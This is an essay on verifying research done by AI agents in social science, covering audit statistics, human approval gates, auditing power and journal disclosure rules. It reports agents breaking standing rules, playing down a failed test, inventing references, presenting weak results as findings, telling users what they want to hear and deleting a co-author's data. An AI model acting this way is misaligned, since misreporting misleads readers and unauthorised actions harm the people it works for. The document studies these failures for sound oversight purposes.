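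The estimated total depends heavily on the overlap. With 5 errors in common, it would be 24, with 7 still undetected, and with 7 in common, it would be about 17, with 2 undetected. False alarms matter even more. If each auditor had 3 false findings, none of them shared, the real counts would be 9 and 7, and the estimated total would fall from 20 to about 10.

The formula assumes that both auditors examined the same material and worked independently, so that one finding an error doesn't make the other more likely to find it. Copies of one model will often break this assumption, because they tend to notice and miss the same things. Suppose there are 20 errors, and the auditors find 12 and 10 of them. If their successes have a correlation of 0.4, about the same as the correlation between the errors of Kohli's AI judges, they would have about 8 findings in common, instead of the 6 expected if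 they were independent. The formula would then give 12 × 10 / 8 = 15 errors in total. The auditors would have found 14, so they would conclude that only one remained when there were actually six.

Shared blind spots are worse. Suppose a study contains 40 errors, and 20 of them are design errors that neither auditor can recognise. If the auditors independently find 60% and 50% of the other 20, they will on average find 12 and 10, with 6 in common. These are the same numbers as in the first example, so the formula again estimates 20 errors in total and 4 unseen, but 24 are unseen.

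The formula gives too high a total when auditors divide the work. If one reads mostly the code and the other mostly the text, they will have few findings in common. With only 2 in common, the formula would give 60. Both auditors should therefore cover the whole study, but they should be likely to miss different errors, as a specialist in the subject and an AI model might be. Planting a few errors of each kind will show whether they share a blind spot. If neither finds any of the planted design errors, their estimate covers only the other kinds.

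## Where human review reduces failures

An audit starts after the agent has finished, but a person can also step in during the study at a human gate, where the pipeline stops until someone approves the next stage. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested human gates in 280 research runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### The 280-run experiment

The main experiment used 200 of the runs to compare two ways of organising the same model. In the unsupervised arm, agents chose a question, wrote the code that built the dataset and estimated the effect, and drafted a paper, all without human intervention. In the constrained arm, the model only did work such as proposing questions, criticising designs and writing text, while fixed R code handled the data and statistics. A person had to approve the research question, the identification strategy and, at the end, publication.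 Agents that did the same job in both arms had identical prompts.

Each arm had 25 runs on each of four datasets. Three are modern health datasets: UK Biobank, the China Health and Nutrition Survey (CHNS) and the China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study (CHARLS). The fourth is a set of population registers from Liaoning in north-east China, dating from about 1749 to 1909.

Three experts graded each run without being told which arm it came from, and the majority decided the grade. They required data that could answer the question, a credible identification strategy, and text that agreed with the results and cited real sources.

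| | Constrained | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Critical failure | 16% | 72% |
| Question not feasible | 17% | 63% |
| Identification strategy not credible | 35% | 69% |
| Text not consistent with results or sources | 22% | 71% |

Zhu and colleagues had predicted that constraints would help most on data unlike anything in the model's training. Since nobody outside Anthropic knows what that training contained, they used the number of search results in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, as a rough measure of how familiar each dataset was.

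| Dataset | Failures, constrained | Failures, unsupervised | PubMed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 12% | 64% | 18,601 |
| CHNS | 16% | 72% | 15,772 |
| CHARLS | 20% | 64% | 5,175 |
| Liaoning registers | 16% | 88% | 2 |

The gap between the arms is 72 percentage points for the Liaoning registers and averages 51 for the other three datasets. That fits the prediction, but the 21-point difference has a standard error of about 12, so it could be due to chance. The other three datasets don't follow the predicted pattern among themselves, since CHARLS is the least familiar of them but has the smallest gap.

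The experts also assigned each failed run to its most serious type of failure.

| Main failure | Constrained | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible question | 4 | 17 |
| Data processing or code | 1 | 1 |
| Identification strategy | 5 | 15 |
| Invented references or facts | 3 | 21 |
| Text that misinterprets the results | 3 | 18 |
| Total | 16 | 72 |

The constrained arm had 56 fewer failures, and the last two types account for 33 of that difference. These are faults in the written paper, and some are easy to find without an expert, since a program can check whether a cited article exists.

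The experts found only one data-processing failure in each arm, more likely because they missed most errors of this kind than because fixed code is reliable, as Zhu and colleagues conclude. The unsupervised agents wrote their own code and also had only one such failure. Under the rubric, the experts checked whether the reported coefficients matched the estimation output, and results from wrongly filtered data would pass that check. In the multiverse study of finance papers, an auditing agent read the scripts and reported critical errors in about 15% of them, even though newer models had written the scripts.

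### Runs that a person stopped

In the constrained arm, the failure rate on each of the three criteria is higher than the overall failure rate of 16%. This is possible because Zhu and colleagues recorded a run as contained, not failed, if the person at a gate refused to approve the study because of a flaw. At least 19 of the 100 constrained runs (35 − 16) must have failed a criterion without counting as failures.

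That is a fair way to count flawed papers that leave the pipeline, but it can't measure the gatekeeper's judgment, because a gate that rejected every study would have a failure rate of zero. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many runs the gates stopped, or whether any of those studies were sound.

A fairer comparison would count every run that failed at least one criterion. That is about 72% of runs in the unsupervised arm and between 35% and 74% in the constrained arm. The constrained rate is 35% if the failures overlapped completely, and 74% (17 + 35 + 22) if no run failed more than one criterion. Failures in the unsupervised arm overlapped heavily, with 203 failed criteria among 72 failed runs. If failures in the constrained arm overlapped as much, its rate is close to 35%, which is about half the unsupervised rate instead of less than a quarter.

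Readers who see only the approved papers need to know what share of them were flawed. If the gates stopped 19 runs, that share was 20% (16 of 81). If they stopped 40, it was 27% (16 of 60).

The grading may also have favoured the constrained arm. A stopped run ends with a record of a person's refusal, which no unsupervised run has, so the experts could have recognised that it came from the constrained arm. The published rubric has no rule for grading such a run. Two of the three researchers had designed the constrained system, HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research).

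The clearest result is probably for identification. With stopped runs included, 35% of constrained runs lacked a credible identification strategy, compared with 69% of unsupervised runs. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 21 to 47 percentage points. This is a large improvement, but more than a third of the supervised studies still could not support a causal claim.

### Fixed code and gates tested separately

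The two arms differed in both code and gates, so Zhu and colleagues did another 80 runs on CHNS and CHARLS to separate the effects of each. The table shows the share of runs that failed, with 20 runs in each cell.

| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the agent | 45% | 70% |

The evidence is stronger for fixed code than for the human attention that the paper's title credits. By row, 11 of 40 runs failed with fixed code and 23 of 40 without it, a difference of nearly three standard errors. By column, 13 of 40 failed with gates and 21 of 40 without them, a difference of just under two standard errors. The counting rule also favored the gates, because a run that a person stopped couldn't count as a failure.

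Some of the benefit of the gates may come from extra AI agents rather than from people. In the main experiment, the constrained arm had additional agents that worked on approval at the gates, and the unsupervised arm did not.

The first gate, where a person chooses the research question, may have done little to improve feasibility. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier version of the system, also run on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Before any human selection, 87% of the questions its agent proposed were feasible when it received a description of the dataset's variables and missing values, compared with 41% when it received only the dataset's name and a broad topic. In the later experiment, after a person had chosen, 83% of constrained runs had a feasible question. The datasets and graders differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that human selection made questions more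 feasible.

Fixed code would have helped in the eye-disease experiment, where the agent broke the researchers' rule about injections in every completed run. A program whose formula someone had already checked would have followed the rule every time. In *New tools for research in the age of AI* (2026), a talk to economists, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham of Yale warned that telling an agent never to do something doesn't guarantee that it won't, even if the instruction is in a file of standing rules. He said that only hard-coded constraints are truly safe. He was discussing the permissions people give agents, but the point also applies to statistics.

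Fixed code has drawbacks. Someone has to write and test it, it covers only the methods they included, and a bug in it can affect every study that uses it. It would also apply a wrong definition, such as the outdated list of counties in the invented mail-ballot study, just as an agent's code would.

Gates and fixed code should also strengthen each other, because approving a plan means little if the code then does something else. The results support this only weakly. Removing both safeguards raised the failure rate by 50 percentage points, while the increases from removing each one alone add up to 40. The 10-point difference amounts to two runs out of 20, and Zhu and colleagues call the pattern exploratory.

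In the experiment, runs that combined fixed code, gates and extra agents produced far fewer flawed papers than unsupervised runs of the same model. Fixed code and gates probably each contributed. Gates probably helped partly by blocking bad studies instead of improving them, and the size of their effect is uncertain. Newer models may also fail less often without supervision, which would leave fewer failures for either safeguard to prevent.

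### A failed test that the agents played down

One CHNS run shows how human review at a gate can help in ways that more AI review may not. The system proposed to study whether China's New Rural Cooperative Medical Scheme, a health-insurance programme, reduced inflammation. It would compare rural residents, who were eligible, with urban residents before and after the scheme began. The outcome came from a blood test, so it didn't depend on self-reported health. The person at the first gate approved the question.

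The fixed code then ran a pre-trend test, which showed that the two groups were already diverging before the policy. One pre-policy estimate was four standard errors from zero, and a joint test of all the pre-policy estimates also rejected parallel trends. Early drafts of the paper understated the problem and suggested that the analysis might still work on part of the sample. Over several rounds, the reviewing agents began treating the failed test as a reason not to publish. The person responsible for final approval then refused it because the estimates could not be interpreted causally.

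Zhu and colleagues present this as a success for the system as a whole. The fixed code ran the test whether or not its result was welcome, and the later reviews made the failure explicit. But the second gate is meant to judge the identification strategy, and the study passed it with a failed test on record. Zhu and colleagues don't explain why. The system then estimated effects, and drafted and revised a paper, before anyone stopped it.

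In a CHARLS run, repeated review led the system to weaken its claim instead of refusing to make one. The study tested whether insurance for urban employees makes older people use more outpatient care. It used machine learning to adjust for many differences between people, but changes in insurance coverage were closely tied to retirement, and people often retire because their health has declined. The first drafts claimed that insurance increased the use of care, but the final version reported only an association. A person who asked at the second gate why people's insurance changes could have found the problem with retirement before the system estimated anything.

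### Judging a design before the results are visible

A reviewer who reads a finished paper already knows its result, and this affects how hard they look for mistakes. Suppose 100 studies each contain a design error, which produces the result the reviewer expects in 50 of them and a surprising result in the other 50. If the reviewer catches 80% of the errors behind surprising results but only 20% of those behind expected ones, 10 flawed studies with surprising results and 40 with expected results get through. The literature would then contain four times as many errors that support what people already believed as errors that contradict it.

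A reviewer who judges the same 100 designs without seeing results has no reason to treat the two groups differently. They might still miss 50 errors, but about 25 would point in each direction. Pre-registration relies on the same idea. HLER enforces it in software, so the person can't see the final estimates before approving the identification strategy.

A study is also easier to reject at the design stage, when only a few minutes of machine time are lost. Rejecting a finished paper means giving up a result that someone may want to publish, which makes it tempting to look for a repair instead, as happened in the early drafts of the health-insurance study.

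A reviewer who must approve the design before seeing the results can still use some of the data. A pre-trend test, for example, needs only outcomes from before the policy. The code can show the pre-policy estimates and withhold the later ones until the reviewer approves the design.

But reviewers at an early gate can't catch later errors. In an experiment on everyday tasks by He and colleagues, one plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose a travel itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could edit only the plan, 3% of attempts succeeded, compared with 23% when they could intervene only during execution. Similarly, the publication gate is the only one of the three where a person can catch invented references or a misinterpreted result.

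### What to ask of a design document

At the second gate, the reviewer should look for choices that would change the answer. These questions would cover most of those choices in the mail-ballot study.

- **Which number would answer the question?** "The effect on turnout" can mean several things. Suppose turnout rises by 1 point in a city county with 900,000 voters and by 5 points in nine rural counties with 100,000 voters between them. The average county gained 4.6 points, but turnout among all voters rose by only 1.4.
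- **Why did some counties adopt the policy and others not?** If counties adopted it because turnout was already rising, the comparison will credit the policy with a rise that would have happened anyway.
- **What did the comparison counties do in those years?** The document may record only that they didn't join the programme.
- **How many cases does each estimate rest on?** If only four counties adopted the policy in a given year, the data can't support a separate estimate for them that adjusts for five characteristics.
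- **Which of these choices did the agent make?** The researcher may be seeing some definitions for the first time.
- **What finding would make us abandon the design?** A rule written in advance, such as stopping if the joint pre-trend test rejects at the 5% level, would have ended the health-insurance study at the second gate.

At the 5% level, the stopping rule would reject one sound design in 20. In a small sample, the test can also easily miss a real difference in trends, so a reviewer should treat a pass as weak evidence.

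Goldsmith-Pinkham recommends having the agent question the researcher about the plan before starting work. This could expose a gap that neither had noticed. For example, if the agent asks whether to include special elections, the researcher has to decide. But an agent that wrongly assumes it knows the answer won't ask, so the researcher still needs questions of their own.

### Approving work that looks fine

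A review gate helps only if the reviewer actually judges the work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied programmers who received correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a silent defect. They distinguish surface checking from evaluating what matters for the task, finding the defect and fixing it. The record of an approval doesn't show whether the reviewer did all of this or only the surface check.

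People often check something easier than the work itself. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers described reviewing an agent's plan instead of its code, assuming the agent had followed the plan. That assumption is fairly safe with fixed code, but not when the agent writes its own. Some developers also relied on test results, though several pointed out that this check is only as good as the tests.

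Better tools for reading an agent's record help less than users think. In a study for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 participants found errors faster with an interface designed for finding them. But *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), which reviews such studies, notes that the interface raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. The same review describes a small study in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of the assistant's output. If reviewers disengage in the same way, the publication gate gets the least attention, although it has the most material to check.

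People's opinions of a review method are also a poor guide to its value. Ghosh and colleagues asked some participants to identify the assumptions behind an AI-written plan, some to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some to do both. Participants rated the combination as more helpful than either exercise alone, but in the raw results it did not produce more accurate feedback than identifying assumptions alone.

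Reviewers can also make a plan worse. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the three good plans each scored 5 out of 5 for quality, but their average scores fell to between 4.3 and 4.8 after people had the chance to edit them. For one of these tasks, the success rate fell from 95% to 75% when the agent carried out the edited plans on its own. The worst plan improved only from 2.0 to about 2.4. Experts should do better, but someone still needs to recheck a design after a reviewer changes it.

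The economist Scott Cunningham, who has written more than fifty essays about research with Claude Code, thinks agents take away the feeling of knowing that researchers used to get partly from doing the work themselves (*Returning home update*, 2026). Someone who has spent a week merging election files remembers which county had two spellings and roughly how many rows to expect. When an agent does the merge, its user sees a finished number without any sense of where it came from. Cunningham notes that managers of large research teams have long worked this way, but they had usually done such work themselves earlier in their careers. The feeling doesn't prove the work is right, since people have also felt sure of spreadsheets that turned out to be wrong.

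### When there is more work than people can review

The main objection to human gates is that people can't keep up. One HLER run costs about a dollar and takes 20 to 25 minutes, so a single pipeline could produce around 20 studies in a working day. A person who spent 15 minutes at each of the three gates could review only about 10, and a researcher could run several pipelines at once.

Cunningham points out that more output can mean more errors even if agents make fewer mistakes per study. If 100 studies have an error rate of 25%, 25 are wrong. If agents reduce the rate to 12% but researchers produce 300 studies, 36 are wrong. Goldsmith-Pinkham calls unchecked work "verification debt" and says it builds up faster the more a researcher delegates. He admits he has a lot of it because he usually lets agents work without asking for permission.

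How much output will grow is uncertain. Goldsmith-Pinkham doesn't expect the number of papers to explode, because good questions and credible identification strategies are still hard to find. In *Research in the Time of AI*, an essay in his newsletter, he adds that concern for their reputation will restrain some researchers. But he also warns that if every academic wrote only slightly more, there would be a huge number of new papers to review.

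Approval gates partly address the objection, because a pipeline that waits for approval can't produce finished papers faster than people approve designs. The backlog is then short plans instead of long papers, and a researcher can discard most of the plans before spending time on results. But a long queue may push reviewers to approve plans after a glance. Zhu and colleagues did not record how long anyone spent at a gate, so we can't tell from their experiment how much human time the lower failure rate required, or how quickly the benefit would disappear if reviewers hurried.

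## How much checking a result needs before it is used

Researchers can't review everything their agents produce, so they have to decide how sure they need to be of each result. That depends on how likely the result is to be wrong after it passes a check, and on what happens if someone relies on it when it is wrong.

### The chance of error after a passed check

Suppose 40 of every 100 studies by agents contain a serious error, and an audit catches 80% of those without rejecting any sound studies. The audit stops 32 flawed studies and passes the other 8, along with the 60 sound ones. About 12% of the studies that pass (8 of 68) still contain a serious error.

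A second audit that catches 80% of those 8 flawed studies would leave 1.6 among 61.6, or about 3%. If the second auditor shares most of the first one's blind spots and catches only a quarter of the 8, 6 of the remaining 66 would be flawed, or about 9%, though the audit may cost just as much.

Real auditors also reject sound work. Let d be the share of flawed studies an audit catches and f the share of sound studies it wrongly rejects. Then

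odds of an error after a pass = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

In the example, the odds start at 40 to 60, or 0.667. The first audit multiplies them by 0.2, which gives 0.133, or a probability of 12% (0.133 / 1.133). If d equals f, as with an auditor that flags 90% of flawed studies and 90% of sound ones, a pass does not change the odds.

### Published figures for these assumptions

The starting error rate could be far from 40%. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, 72% of unsupervised runs had a critical failure, and at least about 20% of the papers that passed the human gates had one too. If an audit catches 80% of the wrong papers, 34% of the papers that pass the audit are still wrong at the first rate, and 5% at the second. Both rates come from runs that used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the experts who graded the runs probably missed many errors in the code.

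Estimates of auditing power vary even more. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured how well an AI auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, finds faults in code written by Claude Haiku 4.5. The auditor saw each task's description and some tests that the code had already passed. Hidden tests determined which programs were faulty. The auditor caught 10.7% of the faulty programs in one reading. In eight readings it caught 30.0% (95% confidence interval 20% to 41%), but it also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs.

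Dong repeated the experiment on steps from scientific research problems. When the task description opened with the whole problem, the auditor sometimes objected that a single step didn't solve all of it. Naming the step as the task reduced these objections. The last two columns of the table apply the formula, assuming that 40% of programs are faulty.

| Audit | Faulty programs caught | Correct programs flagged | Programs that pass, of 100 | Share of those still faulty |
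|---|---|---|---|---|
| General code, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 78 | 36% |
| Scientific code, one reading, step named | 61.7% | 19.8% | 63 | 24% |
| Scientific code, eight readings, step named | 72.8% | 36.0% | 49 | 22% |
| Scientific code, eight readings, whole problem | 87.7% | 68.7% | 24 | 21% |

The audit in the last row catches the most faults, but it also rejects most of the correct code, so a pass from it is hardly better evidence that a program is correct than a pass from the audit above. If a person examined every flagged program and cleared all the correct ones and none of the faulty ones, the share still faulty would fall to 8%, but that person would have to examine 76 of every 100 programs.

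An auditor with only the task description could not have found some of the missed faults. In the general-code test, the first three families of models missed the faults in 57 programs on every reading. Two AI raters judged that the description didn't determine the right answer for 44 of those programs. Someone auditing code against a design document faces the same difficulty if the document doesn't specify whether to count special elections.

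AI reviewers do better on errors in the text of a paper. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints and tested twelve review systems. The two best, one of which was the researchers' own system, Skepthical, found 61% and 71% of the errors in astrophysics papers, and 77% and 81% in machine-learning papers. These rates are close to the 80% in the example, but the planted errors were mistakes such as a changed sign in an equation or a figure in the abstract that disagreed with the body. An outdated definition of treatment would probably be much harder to find, because it contradicts nothing in the paper.

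How many errors an AI review finds depends heavily on the model, so a researcher who knows only that "an AI reviewed the paper" knows very little about how well it was checked. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%.

A second check adds most when it works differently from the first. Dong's eight readings of general code caught half as many faults as they would have if they had been independent, which would be about 60% (1 − 0.893⁸). In a test with 140 faulty data items, a program that checked the data against their documentation flagged 92, and an AI auditor flagged 20 (42%) of the 48 that the program missed. The auditor's overall rate was similar, at 46%, so the two checks were nearly independent.

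A third test shows why a single figure for d can mislead. A program that traced every reported number to its source flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their own results files or logs. It flagged none of the 25 fabricated results that matched across the report, results files and logs, while the AI auditor flagged 23 of them. Passing the tracing check is therefore strong evidence against a copying mistake, but it doesn't make a consistent fabrication any less likely.

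### Matching the checks to the use

A check is worth doing if the loss it prevents, on average, exceeds its cost:

chance of an error × share of errors caught × loss from relying on a wrong result > cost of the check

Suppose a result has a 40% chance of containing an error, and an eight-hour audit would catch 80% of errors. The audit is worth doing if a wrong result would cause a loss equivalent to more than 25 hours of work (8 / (0.4 × 0.8)). If the audit finds no error, the chance that the result contains one falls to about 12%. A second, independent audit is then worth doing if the loss would exceed 85 hours. If the second audit would catch only a quarter of the remaining errors, that threshold rises to 272 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

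It is optimistic to assume that an eight-hour audit catches 80% of errors, since the human-only teams in the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues caught only about 22% of known errors in seven hours. At that rate, the first audit saves more time than it takes only when more than about 90 hours are at stake. When the stakes are high, a weak audit is worth doing but leaves too much risk, and a different kind of check will usually help more than repeating the audit.

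The table lists suggested checks for four common uses of a result. Each row adds to the checks in the row above. The times are rough guesses, and nobody has tested a scale like this.

| Use | Who bears the cost of a mistake | Checks before use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private exploration | The researcher, who may lose a few days | Read the main definitions, compare the number of cases with what the data should contain, and label the result "unchecked" | Minutes |
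| Working paper | Colleagues who cite it or build on it | Check the definitions against outside sources, rerun the code from the raw data, and trace every headline claim | A day or two |
| Journal article | Everyone who relies on the literature, sometimes for decades | Have someone else rebuild the main variable and estimate, and have a specialist judge the design | One to two weeks |
| Policy decision | People who never chose to rely on the study | Have a second team rebuild the whole study, test each choice that could reverse the decision, and compare the result with other evidence | Weeks |

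Private exploration needs little checking because researchers use it to decide what to look at next. A wrong lead wastes some time, and the later study will often expose it. But an exploratory number can end up in a talk or a grant application without anyone having decided that it was ready. False negatives are also easy to overlook, since a researcher who drops a good idea after a faulty analysis may never return to it.

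When a working paper contains an error, much of the harm falls on other people. A researcher who considers only the harm to themselves will check too little, which is one reason for journals and funders to set minimum standards. The harm grows further when the paper is published, because later studies may use its data or take its conclusion for granted.

Checks for a policy decision should focus on errors that would change what the government does. Suppose a state will pay for mail ballots only if they raise turnout by at least 3 points. In the invented study with mislabelled counties, the reported effect is 2 points and the true effect is 4, so that error reverses the decision. An error that moved the estimate from 2.0 to 2.3 would not change it. A pilot in a few counties needs less checking than a permanent statewide law, since the state can end the pilot if turnout doesn't rise.

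### Two papers that subject experts rejected

For a journal article, a specialist's reading can be the most useful check, because a paper can be free of technical errors and still fail to answer its question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers on machine learning. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The people who wrote the original papers then graded its work as if reviewing it for a conference.

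The agent did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The experts objected that the choices of data and experiments were unprincipled and that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. The agent had proposed ideas much like those in the original papers, but rejected them after testing them on small datasets it had picked by hand or made up. It then presented these weak negative results as findings.

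A short calculation shows how little such a result can mean. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and the test is so small that it would detect a real effect only 20% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the hypothesis is true falls only to

0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 46%

The 0.95 is the probability of finding no significant effect when there is no effect. The code could be correct, and the sentence "we found no significant effect" could match the log exactly, so someone tracing the claim to the data would find no error. But someone who knows the subject would see that the dataset was too small to settle the question.

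Missing expertise was only part of the problem. The agent sent its drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and they never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the objections that the experts later made, but the agent added caveats instead of changing its approach, and it finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. A researcher who received only the final paper would have seen many caveats, which can look like a sign of care.

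Two papers are too few to show how often this happens. The experts also knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. In social science, the equivalent check would be to ask a scholar who has studied voting for years whether the comparison could answer the question, and to let that person reject the study.

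### What journals and funders require

The rules in force in late 2026 agree that authors are responsible for what they publish. The American Journal of Political Science's *AJPS AI Policy*, updated on 11 August, makes authors accountable for every citation, statistic and analysis, and bars them from listing an AI tool as an author. The American Economic Review's *Editorial Policy* has the same two rules, so neither journal would accept the title page of *Verdicts, Not Evidence*, which names Claude as author. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock 2026) gives the usual reason, that nobody can hold an agent morally responsible for its work.

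Disclosure rules differ more. The political science journal asks authors to name each tool and the tasks it performed, to state whether a person reviewed, edited or approved the output, and to give the version and approximate dates when available. The rule covers research design as well as code and text, and editors can decline a paper if its authors don't comply. The economics journal asks for a brief description of any AI used "in the preparation of the manuscript", which doesn't clearly cover an agent that ran the analysis.

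The economists' rules are stricter for data and code. The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* requires the raw data, the programs that clean and analyse them, and a guide linking each program to the results it produces. The association's data editor checks whether these files reproduce the results. The policy does not mention AI, prompts or logs, but the data editor's office publishes *AEA Replication Package Preparation*, a set of instructions for AI agents that help authors assemble the files.

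In their August 2026 survey, *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues asked what an outsider needs to check an agent's work. Their reporting checklist links each disclosure to the failure it would expose. They also recorded what the developers of 24 research systems, mostly for machine learning, had made public. About 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run. The table compares some of the items they looked for with the journals' rules.

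| Item in the survey | American Journal of Political Science, AI policy | American Economic Association and its *Review* |
|---|---|---|
| Stages the AI carried out | Required, by task | Brief description at submission |
| Where people intervened | Whether a person reviewed, edited or approved the output | Not required |
| Code | Not covered by the AI policy | Required before acceptance |
| Execution logs | Not required | Not required |
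| How the authors chose which results to report | Not required | Not required |

The last two rows are serious gaps. An agent could run 41 analyses and report only the most striking one. Its user could truthfully declare that Claude wrote the code and a person approved it, and the deposited code would reproduce the reported number. Neither journal's rules would reveal this kind of search, which Gunsilius and colleagues measured.

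Rules elsewhere are similar. *Our framework for responsible AI use in research and reviewing* sets out the policy of OBHDP, a journal on organisational behaviour. Editors see a disclosure form during review, and the journal publishes the form with the article. If AI played an important part in the method, the paper itself must describe it. The medical journals covered in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) now require a disclosure statement in every published paper and promise not to penalise authors for using AI.

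In August, the US Office of Research Integrity issued guidance for research paid for by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health. According to Mondaq's *ORI's Guidance On AI Misconduct*, researchers must name every generative AI tool they use, explain how they used it and verify the results. Undisclosed use in producing or processing data may be evidence of fabrication or falsification. Disclosure doesn't protect a researcher whose use of AI departed from accepted practice in the field. Researchers therefore have a strong reason to keep their logs, which could show what they verified.

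*Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Oxford University Press revised its guidelines after 74% of researchers in a survey were unclear about when to disclose AI use. Jessica Hullman argues in *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?* that people also treat mandatory disclosure as a suggestion. As an editor at Science Advances, she has seen a fair amount of heavily AI-written text but no author who mentioned using AI. She wants journals to run their own checks, such as reproducing the main results from the data and code. These checks would catch some errors whether or not authors were honest about using AI.

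Two proposals would close part of the gap. *With Great Powers*, a guide to agents for social scientists, argues that data and code are no longer enough for a replication package, which should also cover the inputs, steps and outputs of the AI process. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, suggests that researchers keep a short record, as they work, of the choices that AI shaped. A short record is more likely to be read than a log of hundreds of steps, but a journal would still need the log, at least to check a sample of entries.

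### How far researchers trust agents

Political scientists disagree about using AI in research. *Revised AJPS Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy for Authors and Reviewers* (2026) says that some scholars welcome it at every stage, while others oppose it for almost everything except copyediting.

Andy Hall is optimistic. His vote-by-mail extension cost about ten dollars, and at that price replication could become routine. Brookings' *The train has left the station*, a commentary by several social scientists, agrees that agents will change the field and suggests that researchers could run robustness checks they used to skip and replicate one another's work more easily. The case for optimism is strongest for rerunning old code. A cheap replication is less useful if it copies the original study's definitions, as Hall's did.

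The same commentary warns of "collective p-hacking". If 200 researchers each use an agent to test a different false hypothesis on one dataset, about 10 will find a significant result by chance, even if each runs only one honest test. If journals publish mainly those 10, no audit of a single paper will reveal the problem. An agent also deleted half of co-author Messing's data while "editing" a file, though he recovered it.

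The political scientist Tom Pepinsky writes in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice* that he would use agents for work that follows consistent rules, such as cleaning data and running regressions, but not for citations, arguments or interpretation. He argues that running a script tests the code, whereas a made-up reference only has to sound right. In his trials, Claude Code misread basic regression results and seemed to guess what he wanted to hear.

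Good evidence supports part of this. Invented references or facts were the most common main failure in the unsupervised runs by Zhu and colleagues. Zubeldia and colleagues found that AI reviewers were also poor at catching false claims about cited work in astrophysics. Skepthical, which had to open the cited papers, found 47% of those errors, and no other system found more than 27%. But code isn't as safe as Pepinsky suggests. In the vote-by-mail study, every reference was real, and the worst error was in coding the counties, which looks like routine data cleaning. A better dividing line may be whether someone can check the output against a source that the agent didn't write.

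M. J. Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, raises a more basic objection in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* (2026), arguing that researchers will adapt their questions to what automated tools can handle and then mistake those questions for everything worth asking about society. Industry funding adds to the pressure to adapt. Crockett does use machine learning, and proposes tools built for specific scientific tasks, open models with clear documentation, and continued support for qualitative and ethnographic research.

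Such tools can currently be much weaker. Zubeldia and colleagues tested two small open models trained specifically to review papers, and each found less than 3% of the planted errors. Larger open models might do much better.

Better auditing doesn't address Crockett's main concern, because an audit starts from a question that someone has already chosen. County returns can show whether turnout rose after a state began mailing ballots, but not whether some people now fill in their ballots at home with a relative watching, or why others leave the envelope unopened. Agents could give researchers more time to interview voters about this, but they also make it easy to spend that time on another study of county returns.
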